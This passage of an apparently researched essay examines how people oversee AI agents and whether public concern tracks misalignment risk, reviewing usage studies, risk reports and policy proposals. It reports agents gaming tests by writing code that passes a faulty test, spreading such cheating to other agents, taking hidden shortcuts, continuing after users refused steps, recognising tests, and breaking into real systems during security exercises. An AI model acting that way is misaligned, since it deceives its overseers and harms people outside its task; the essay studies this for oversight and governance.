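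The rise in interruptions does not necessarily show that users are more vigilant. Someone who approves each step can correct the agent by refusing, so she rarely needs to interrupt it. Once she turns off the approval prompts, interrupting becomes her main way to correct it, and she may do it more often even if she is paying less attention. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic noted.

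Most interruptions also seem to be about getting the work done properly rather than avoiding danger. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself classified, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32 per cent. In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may still have prevented harm.

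Interrupting an agent also requires watching it. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes a few months earlier. Few people will watch a screen for that long, and an agent can delete a folder in less than a second.

The usage figures could therefore be explained by either complacency or a sensible change in how users supervise agents. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could stage a harmless imitation of a dangerous action while experienced users worked with approval prompts turned off, and count how many stopped it in time. The August experiment tested only people who were answering prompts.

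### Risk and freedom across tasks

The February study also looked at whether agents have the least freedom in the riskiest work, as they would if people supervised them according to the danger. Anthropic had Claude score nearly a million individual actions by customers' agents from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, then averaged the scores for groups of similar actions.

| Type of action | Risk | Autonomy |
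|---|---|---|
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Releasing fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

These examples suggest that people give agents less autonomy when the stakes are higher, but they are extreme cases. Across all the groups, risk and autonomy had no simple relationship. Most actions carried little risk, while autonomy varied widely, and a few groups scored high on both. One of these, involving the theft of access keys, scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy, although Anthropic thinks many of the riskiest actions were security tests.

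Anthropic charted the groups but published no correlation coefficient, and a model estimated the scores, so this is weak evidence that users are careless. It is more worrying that some form of human involvement accompanied 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. Approving every step takes longer when a task has more steps, so people may supervise less closely on the tasks where mistakes are hardest to notice.

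### Checking finished work

A user who does not watch an agent can still inspect its work afterwards. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent browsed the web and kept a record of its steps, with screenshots.

In the first study, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common fault, in six attempts, was that the agent estimated a child's ticket price when it could not find one. Only three of the participants affected noticed, and none of those three got the right answer.

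The second study compared ways of summarizing the agent's work. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the steps looked reasonable. Participants caught 39 per cent of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the steps and 65 per cent when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, although the tasks also differed.

The researchers then built a display around that list and compared it with the ordinary record. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display, barely more than the 35 of 48 with the old one. They found errors faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one.

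With such small samples, the study could have missed a real gain in accuracy, and the effect on confidence is also uncertain. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks beside requirements may have been part of the problem, because a tick appeared whenever the agent's record listed a requirement as met, even if it had not been. A clearer display can save people time, but it can also make them more confident when they are wrong.

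### Helping to design the agent

People can also try to control an agent by shaping it before it acts. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in the UK to create agents that would represent their views on household energy. Participants corrected a written description of themselves, tested the agent on three imaginary situations and revised the description when its answers seemed wrong. Ten of the 12 later strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well.

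Fell then gave new questions to the participants and their agents separately, and their answers matched in some cases but not others. Participants sometimes chose neither side of a question, which the agents never did. Whenever a participant and their agent disagreed about slowing electric car charging when renewable generation was low, the agent supported the idea and the participant opposed it. Participants could not see this pattern because each knew only one agent and did not see its answers to the new questions.

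Fell concluded that helping to design an agent may lead people to trust it too much. Participants had corrected the agent's mistakes until its answers looked right, and may have liked it better because they helped to make it. Some changed their own views to match the agent's. But every participant helped to design an agent, so it is unclear whether they would have trusted a ready-made one less. Some of the mismatches may also reflect people changing their minds between the interview and the survey, since views on unfamiliar subjects shift.

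### Control that does not need constant attention

The more reliable controls keep working when the user is tired or not paying attention. In Yan's study, "never" rules blocked 31 unrequested actions without needing anyone's input, but they also blocked 11 actions that the tasks required. For private data, though, a "never" rule would have blocked every unrequested action and no required ones, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it.

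Limits also have to fit the task. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed others as well. Another refused several of an agent's requests while fixing a fault. The agent then stopped asking but carried on, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting those refusals. A refusal is more useful if it rules out the result as well as the particular step.

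Backups and a delay before sending give people another kind of effective control, because they let people correct a mistake after noticing it. A backup would have helped the manager whose agent emptied the trash folder. Neither safeguard helps much once information has reached a stranger.

Prompts may still be useful for the few actions that can't be undone. In the February study, only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared irreversible. If agents asked only about those, a person who now answers 100 prompts a day would usually see one or none. The students who used OpenClaw wanted something like this, and Pochampally and colleagues concluded that people want to set an agent's freedom separately for each type of action. People would probably catch more problems with rare, plainly worded prompts than with frequent technical ones, but no experiment has tested this with actions that are truly irreversible.

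The automated check was the most effective safeguard in the tester study, but it protects users by making the decision for them, so those who value the final say lose part of it. Constant prompts about technical commands leave users with the final say but, on present evidence, mainly reassure them. The same is true of a summary that users do not check, or a personalized agent that they have tested on only a few questions.

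## Whether perceived risk tracks the risk of misalignment

Approval prompts can make people feel safer without protecting them much, so a user's sense of safety is a poor measure of a safeguard. Public concern may be an equally poor measure of how dangerous agents are. Companies and governments can treat public concern as a warning if it rises and falls with the risk of misalignment, but they need other evidence if it mostly follows news coverage or dislike of AI companies.

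### What tracking could mean

Perceived risk can be accurate in three ways. People may have about the right overall level of concern, may correctly judge some uses of agents to be more dangerous than others, or may grow more worried when evidence of danger grows. Any of these can happen without the others. Similarly, a thermometer that always reads ten degrees too high still ranks days correctly from coldest to hottest and rises when the weather warms up, while one stuck at 15 degrees is exactly right on some days but can't detect a heatwave.

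Different decisions require perceived risk to be accurate in different ways. A legislature considering a ban on agents needs to know whether the overall level of concern is right. A bank choosing which actions should require a customer's approval needs people to rank the risks of those actions correctly, but could manage if they overestimated all of them. A regulator who expects the public to notice when a new generation of agents is more dangerous than the last needs public concern to respond to evidence.

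People may also worry about agents for reasons other than misalignment. Suppose an agent that pays a household's bills drains the bank account. This is misuse if a thief told it to, and an error if it misread a £40.00 bill as £4,000 and paid that amount. It is misalignment if the agent paid for expensive express transfers, against the account holder's wishes, to clear the list of unpaid bills sooner. Clerks who process such payments may also lose their jobs, even if the agent works perfectly. A survey question about "the risk of AI" covers all of these, so a clerk who answers "very concerned" could be right even if the risk of misalignment were zero.

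Real incidents are harder to classify. Claude models that had been told their security exercises were simulated broke into real organizations' systems through an accidental internet connection. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals, a position it later retreated from. Both explanations can be partly true, because the misconfiguration explains how the models reached real systems but not why they carried on if there were signs that the systems were real.

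### Why there is no accident rate

Nobody has a figure for misaligned actions by AI agents equivalent to Ritchie's deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity. Developers see only some of what their agents do, users may not notice or report a harmful action, and there is no agreed unit of use by which to divide the number of such actions.

Anthropic's count of break-ins depended on which transcripts it searched. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a first scan of about 141,000 test transcripts found three incidents. The scan missed a fourth because it left out a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests and training unrelated to security. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The wider search found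 the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of about one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The first rate is more than 2,500 times the second, even though the larger search found one more incident. In many of the added transcripts, Claude probably had no outside system to break into, so they are weak evidence of restraint. Neither rate covers customers' ordinary use of agents.

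Other tests give much higher figures. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that in nine of 43 runs, about one in five, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were switched off. The result is a serious warning about what the model may do under those conditions, but a household should not expect the same rate when its agent runs errands.

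### Anthropic's argument and METR's review

Without a rate, analysts have to assess the risk by argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, breaks its conclusion about misalignment into several claims. Some concern misalignment that the company already knows about, and others concern misalignment that might appear only in certain contexts or might pervade a model's behaviour undetected. Anthropic considered severe, pervasive misalignment very unlikely, partly because of its experience with earlier models and partly because of its tests of the new ones. It also thought the models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. It thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if pervasive misalignment did exist.

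Anthropic listed several ways this reasoning could fail. For example, models might be better at acting covertly, or might recognize tests more often, than the company believes. A model that recognizes a test can behave well during it and differently afterwards. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses the same difficulty and describes the monitoring and adversarial audits that OpenAI uses alongside fixed tests.

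The best outside check comes from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

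The reason for a low risk estimate matters as much as the estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 5 per cent chance of being seriously misaligned and, if it is, a 1 per cent chance of being capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The risk is then 0.05 per cent. If its successor is no better aligned but has a 20 per cent chance of being capable enough, the risk rises to 1 per cent, a twentyfold increase from greater capability alone. A year without a disaster could reasonably reassure people about the old model, but it would be poor evidence that the new one is safe.

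Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight". They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers changed no conclusions. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the separate danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

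### A rising assessment

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the company's models from the summer of 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that contribute to a catastrophe. By August 2026 the company had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to a commentary on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Neither rating comes with a number, so it is hard to say how much public concern would have had to rise to match the increase.

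By contrast, Pew found that the share of American adults more concerned than excited about AI's growing place in daily life rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, after ChatGPT became popular, and was still 50 per cent in 2025. Between 2023 and 2025, agents that could run commands and send messages came into wider use, but the figure barely changed. This is only weak evidence that public concern does not respond to the spread of agents, because the question does not mention agents or misalignment. Some people may have become more worried about AI acting on its own while others became less worried about chatbots.

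### Signs that people cannot see

People react to what they can observe or easily imagine. The students who used OpenClaw objected to an email sent without permission, and participants in the chat experiment were alarmed when an agent with all their personal information tried to reveal a secret. Both reactions are sensible, but evidence about misalignment often concerns behaviour that users would never see and that is sometimes hard even for developers to see. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which shortcuts that a model openly discussed became rarer, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. A fall in visible misbehaviour can therefore reassure people when it should not.

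An agent's autonomy is easier to observe, but it had no simple relationship with estimated risk in Anthropic's usage data. Whether an agent works alone or alongside other agents may also matter, and few customers would think to ask about it.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether agents pick up bad behaviour from one another. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, much as a pupil might by finding the answer sheet and copying it, mistakes included.

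Each agent received a programming problem with several tests, one of which was faulty and passed only if the program gave a wrong answer. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could report the problem or submit correct code that failed the faulty test. A cheating agent wrote code that gave the wrong answer on that test's input.

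Some agents worked alone, while others could open a shared file of their teammates' code. In most versions, the file marked code as accepted if it had passed the visible tests and rejected if it had not. The results below all come from several experiments on one OpenAI model.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the problem | 7% |
| A sentence explaining that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
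| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The jump from 7 to 94 per cent exaggerates the effect of the teammate's example, because the agents who saw the cheat had also read the sentence about acceptance. In a fairer comparison, Vaid planted the cheat and gave every agent the rest of the information. One accepted cheat raised the share from 44 to 96 per cent in the same model, from 9 to 86 per cent in an older OpenAI model, and from 17 to 58 per cent in a third model.

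Catching a cheat did not reliably prevent further cheating. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the rejected code cheated. They may have learned a method from that code, since it was the only code they could see that passed the faulty test. A warning from an honest agent worked much better, but only if it came before the cheat was marked as accepted in the shared file. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the cheat was unmarked, compared with 82 per cent when it was already marked as accepted.

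Cheating could also carry over to new work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though nobody else's work was in view, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, most of the difference disappeared (39 per cent against 32).

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, and ended at 12 per cent when they posted warnings. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the rest 2 per cent. But on another problem all 3,055 submissions followed the rule, so whether cheating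 spreads depends heavily on the task.

These are large effects in a narrow setting. Every task was a programming puzzle with a faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and one model accounts for about 16,000 of the 20,111 agents, a total that counts each agent once per round it worked. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This does not show that Claude models in general resist such influence, since another team found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

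There is some evidence that undesired behaviour spreads between agents outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case in which it seems to have spread through a message board, although the agents that found the board may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

Customers would have had little chance of noticing the problem in these experiments, because they would have received code marked as passing its tests. That same mark caused the cheating to spread. A safety test of one agent working alone would also have missed most of the cheating. If a poll asked customers to rate the danger of "a coding agent" and "a team of coding agents", the ratings might differ, but probably because a team sounds more powerful, not because customers had thought about how agents influence one another.

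### The public compared with experts

Researchers often use expert judgments in place of the missing accident rate. In a study published in 2026, Philipp Brauner and colleagues asked 1,110 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 scenarios involving AI, on subjects including health care, jobs, art and warfare. Participants rated how likely each scenario was, how risky, how useful, and how good or bad it would be overall. On average, the experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did.

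The two groups also weighed risks differently. Brauner and colleagues found that, in people's overall judgements, risk counted about half as much as benefit for the public and about a third as much for the experts. A member of the public and an expert who agreed on how risky and how useful a medical agent was could therefore disagree about whether it was a good idea. This part of the gap is a difference in values, and better information about the agent would not necessarily close it.

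The rest of the gap may come from mistakes by either group. The public may not know how developers test AI systems, and academics who chose to work on AI were probably more hopeful about it to begin with. The scenarios also cover all sorts of harms and benefits from AI, so an expert who rated them as less risky was not necessarily less worried about misalignment.

In a larger American comparison, Pew reported in 2025 that 56 per cent of AI experts, but only 17 per cent of the public, expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Yet 57 per cent of the experts and 55 per cent of the public wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. Ignorance and general pessimism about AI therefore do not fully explain the wish for control, which matters for agents.

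### Experts who disagree

Experts disagree about catastrophic risk, so there is no single expert view for the public to match. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, while the typical estimate was 5 or 10 per cent. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists in AI risk estimated a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and forecasters with excellent records on other subjects estimated 0.38 per cent. Months of exchanging arguments did little to narrow the gap.

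Even a single expert can give different estimates of the risk. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton as saying that, if he were advising governments, he would put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years at 10 per cent. It also quotes him as saying that he actually thinks the existential risk is more than 50 per cent. The two statements cover different periods, so they don't strictly conflict, but a pollster checking whether the public was more or less worried than Hinton would get a different answer from each.

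Experts also have interests and commitments. Employees of AI companies may gain from the technology's success, and people who fear AI are more likely to choose a career in AI safety. Neither fact shows that an expert is wrong. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports a view that is unlikely to help the researcher's employer sell its products. But the average opinion in an expert survey depends on who is invited, and developers would probably give a different average from safety specialists.

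### Headlines about extinction

A common worry is that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. They randomly assigned people to read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate harms, or its benefits, then asked how concerned participants were about various risks.

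The headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about immediate harms. Overall, participants were much more worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence that a person can worry about both at once. It is weaker evidence that the press or politicians can attend to both, because news stories compete for space on the front page and committees have time for only so many hearings.

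The experiments also show that changing only the headline can raise concern about catastrophe. This need not be irrational, since people may infer from a headline that specialists have found something. But participants learned nothing about how any particular system had behaved. To find out whether public concern follows evidence, a researcher would have to compare reactions to well-supported headlines with reactions to equally vivid but unsupported ones.

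### The case that concern is too high

The people best placed to look for catastrophic misalignment in today's agents have mostly judged the risk to be low, and METR agreed, though it criticized the evidence. The Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that he thought most current language models were "pretty well aligned". The most alarming rates of misaligned behavior come from tests that removed safeguards or put models in unusual situations. If people refuse to let an agent compare insurance policies because they have read about machines escaping human control, they lose a benefit and avoid very little danger.

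Some of the alarm has also gone beyond the evidence. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, complains that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent, using language that resembled religion or science fiction and calling for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He runs Anthropic, which sells agents, but the essay mainly warns that the risks are serious. Official language can be dramatic too, as in the title of a U.S. Senate hearing, "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, urged senators at that hearing to rely on factual information about what AI systems had done.

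However, the risk of catastrophe can be low while the risk of smaller harms is high. People can reasonably want protection from deleted messages and false tips to the police, even though these do not threaten civilization. Most people in the polls also wanted agents to ask before acting and did not reject them outright. This demand is modest even if the danger is small.

### The case that concern is too low

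Bensinger and colleagues, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that AI will improve beyond the human level, that systems much more capable than people will pursue goals, and that current methods will very likely give them the wrong goals. They conclude that building such systems with anything like today's techniques would probably cause human extinction. Even a reader who thinks extinction is much less likely could conclude that public concern is too low. With eight billion people alive, a 1 per cent chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, yet Hoes and Gilardi's participants worried more about AI's immediate harms.

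Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition drives every leading developer to spend too little on safety, because falling behind is too damaging. He points to an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and thinks Anthropic has avoided an equally severe incident partly through luck.

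The argument for extinction is mainly about systems that do not exist yet, so it does not show that someone should be frightened of the agent that sorts her email. Its steps are also disputed, especially the claim that these systems will very likely have the wrong goals. But METR's review suggests that the gap between present and future risk is smaller than it looks. If today's risk is low mainly because agents are not capable enough, and developers are working to make them more capable, then calm based on today's agents will not stay justified for long. Hubinger is positive about current models but very worried about later ones.

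### The case that concern has the wrong targets

People may also be about as concerned as they should be, but about the wrong things. The public mostly encounters agents as products, and pollsters ask about flying planes, shopping and answering messages. Anthropic considered its models less likely to cause catastrophic harm when used by customers than when used inside the company, where agents can work on the software and safety tests for later models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) likewise examined agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A poll about booking travel cannot measure concern about these internal agents, and few people know enough about them to be concerned.

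Everyday experience is also a poor way to detect rare failures. Suppose an agent does what its user wants except in one task in a million, when it does something seriously harmful. A person who gives it 20 tasks a day would expect to wait about 137 years to see a failure. A company whose agents perform 100 million tasks a day would cause about 100 failures a day, yet nearly every user would honestly report that the agent was trustworthy.

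Specialists disagree about whether most of the danger comes from AI systems that usually behave acceptably but occasionally fail. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (2026), the researcher Rohan Subramani, writing as RohanS, thinks the risk of an existential catastrophe could exceed 10 per cent even if AI systems behaved acceptably on the vast majority of inputs. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied, without confidence, that systems with consistently bad goals probably account for most of the risk. If Cotton-Barratt is right, people might learn more about the risk by closely observing how systems ordinarily behave, unless the systems hide their goals.

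The evidence for this case is better than for the other two because it requires only comparing features, not establishing an absolute level of risk. Vaid varied what agents saw of one another's work and found large effects that a user would be unlikely to notice. But the case is easy to overstate, because some features that worry people, such as access to money or private data, do increase the damage a misaligned agent can do. Also, a person who objects to an agent acting without her consent may not have estimated the risk of misalignment at all.

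### A study that could decide

Researchers could compare public concern with how agents behave by asking people to predict something countable. They might build 60 agent deployments in copies of real computer systems, where no action could affect outsiders. The deployments would vary in whether the agent asks before acting, how much it can spend, which data it can read, whether it shares a record with other agents, and how closely anyone monitors it. Each agent would attempt 10,000 tasks, some containing a tempting way to break the user's instructions. Independent testers would then search the full logs for violations, including any the agent did not report.

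Before the tests, a random sample of the public and a varied group of AI specialists would read a plain description of each deployment and estimate in how many of the 10,000 tasks the agent would knowingly break an instruction. They would give a number of tasks rather than rate "risk" from 1 to 7, because one person's 5 may be another's 3. Having the specialists make the same estimates would test their accuracy instead of assuming it.

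Suppose three of the agents broke instructions in 5, 50 and 500 tasks respectively. The public's answers might take any of these forms:

| Agent | Actual violations | Concern too high | Concern too low | Wrong targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every purchase, shares a record with 50 other agents | 500 | 5,000 | 50 | 5 |
| Books travel, works alone | 50 | 500 | 5 | 50 |
| Sends messages without asking, works alone | 5 | 50 | 0.5 | 500 |

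In the columns for concern that is too high or too low, people rank the agents correctly and misjudge only the level of risk, so accurate figures could correct them. In the last column, their average estimate is correct, but they would put the strictest rules on the safest agent.

To see whether concern responds to evidence, the researchers could show half the participants the results for 20 of the deployments, then ask everyone about the other 40 again. People who learned that agents with a shared record had cheated often should raise their estimates for similar agents and leave the rest mostly unchanged. If they instead became more worried about every agent, they would be reacting to bad news in general. To separate the effect of evidence from the effect of a vivid story, some participants could read equally dramatic accounts of violations without being told how common they were.

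The study could settle much less about catastrophes. A disaster might come from a failure far too rare to appear in 10,000 tasks, and agents might recognize the closed systems as a test. The researchers could at least record how often agents tried to evade monitoring, which would be a warning sign even if no harm followed. They should also ask participants separately whether each agent should need permission, because someone who correctly predicts that an agent will commit only five violations may still not want it to send messages in her name.

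## Rules for deployment that each view supports

Companies already let agents handle payments, personal data and software, so they need deployment norms now, even though no one can yet measure how well public concern matches the danger. A deployment norm is a rule, default or shared practice about where an agent may act and under what supervision. People who think fear exceeds the danger would set limits by assessed risk, while people who value public judgement would protect those who never chose to be exposed. Those who emphasise trust favour accountable institutions and outside review, and those who worry about complacency would test whether supervision works. A company could try to follow all of this advice, but parts of it conflict.

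### Limits set by assessed risk

Breyer and Sunstein would ask how likely an agent is to cause harm, how bad the harm would be and what people would lose without the agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a similar approach at Dayos, a company that sells automation software. Dayos let an agent run its internal IT help desk and scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

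| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | password resets, access requests | act once the employee who asked has confirmed; a reviewer later audits a sample |
| 30% | failed connections between systems | find the cause and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | live software releases, security changes | nothing |

This approach saves engineers' attention for the requests where mistakes matter most, but it depends on the scores being right. Dayos, for example, treats access requests as fully reversible, although a company that withdraws an impostor's access cannot take back the files she has copied.

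A more general objection is that nobody has an accident rate for misaligned agents, and METR thought the present risk was low mainly because the models had limited capabilities. Limits that suit this year's model may be too loose for the next one. Wildavsky's supporters could reply that companies should start where failures do little damage and learn from them. A company can also cap what an agent spends without knowing how often it makes mistakes, so limiting the size of a loss is more dependable than estimating its probability.

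### Autonomy as a design choice

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. A very capable agent can have low autonomy if it must consult its user before every step. The paper describes five levels, named after the user's role, and illustrates them with a request for a report on the economic effects of generative AI.

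| Level | User's role | How the report gets written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The two divide the work, and the user can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads but asks for advice, and the user can pause it and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone except when it is stuck or needs approval for an important action |
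| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only read its log or switch it off |

IMDA uses a simplified four-stage version of the scheme, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts all five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

But the levels do not measure risk. An agent that can only use a calculator could run unsupervised all day without doing much harm. Feng and colleagues also point out that an agent that can earn money by itself after one simple approval is about as risky as one that needs no approval. They leave open how to prevent "meaningless rubber stamping" by approvers. In the tester study, most people approved a dangerous command, so an agent classified as level 4 may be close to level 5 in practice.

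### The case against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) go further in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, arguing that developers should never build fully autonomous agents. The four researchers, who worked at the AI company Hugging Face, reviewed research and product descriptions and asked what happens to each of 14 values, including accuracy, efficiency, privacy and safety, as people hand over more control.

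Mitchell and colleagues found that some benefits grow with autonomy. For example, an accurate agent can save its user more time if it needs less guidance. But the risks to privacy, security and safety also grow, because an agent that writes and runs its own code can do things its developers did not foresee, and might override the limits they set. The researchers saw no clear benefit in removing human control completely, so they prefer agents that people still partly control.

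They support this with an incident from 1980, when American warning computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and discovered the error. The incident is a good argument for human control when people have independent information and time to use it, but someone approving a command on a busy afternoon often has neither.

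Critics can object that human involvement sometimes makes things worse. Feng and colleagues think full autonomy might be justified if the information is so complex that users would introduce errors, or if the agent works in a closed system and cannot affect the outside world. In the tester study, an automated check caught far more dangerous commands than people did. Mitchell and colleagues could answer that such a check is still a limit set by people, who can also switch the agent off.

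That answer makes the dispute depend on what "fully autonomous" means. Mitchell and colleagues define it as the ability to write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table of levels describes the highest level only as a model that creates and runs new code. Ordinary coding agents already do that, usually within limits. Yet *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of definitions and tests, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Depending on the definition, a law against "fully autonomous agents" might therefore ban popular coding agents or no agent now in use. A clearer law would list what an agent must never be able to change, such as its own permissions, its logs and its off switch.

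Supporters of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level abilities, also argue that it could help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over such a system too. That is fair unless the benefits depend on the system working faster than anyone can supervise it. But they classified possible benefits and harms without measuring how often agents at each level cause harm. Their case is strongest against releasing agents that can act on outside systems, and weaker against studying them in closed systems.

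### People who did not choose the agent

Slovic and Fischhoff's view supports a consent rule that varies with the harm. People affected in minor ways should know that an agent is involved and be able to reach a person who can correct its mistakes. Where the harm could be serious or permanent, the company should get the agreement of those affected first. The view gives less support to the strictest rule, which would forbid an agent to affect anyone who had not agreed to it and would be unworkable, since a professor would have to give permission before a student's agent could email her.

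European law already requires some notice. According to the law firm COBALT, the transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. These include telling people when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. That would help someone who chats with a company's agent, but not the colleagues whose unread messages an agent deleted, because the agent never communicated with them.

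When companies cannot ask everyone affected, a representative group can discuss what the general rules should be. The most direct attempt so far is the forum run by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which used nationally representative samples of the United States and India. Outside organizations, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing materials for balance. Participants were open to riskier uses of agents if users had to approve the final action, and they wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of making assumptions.

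Without percentages, it is unclear how large the majorities were or how far discussion changed people's minds. The Lab has announced a larger forum for 2026. User approval does little to protect third parties, because a user may approve a message that harms its recipient.

The AI companies' involvement in the forum is another reason for caution. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, calls instead for a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. Defenders of the companies' involvement can reply that Meta or PayPal could change its products soon after a forum, while an independent assembly's advice might not be acted on. Companies could address both concerns by letting an independent body run the assembly and promising to respond publicly to each recommendation.

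Local governments can more easily consult the people they serve. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes an assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, where 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing how their county should use AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. The county's decisions affect these residents even if they don't use AI themselves.

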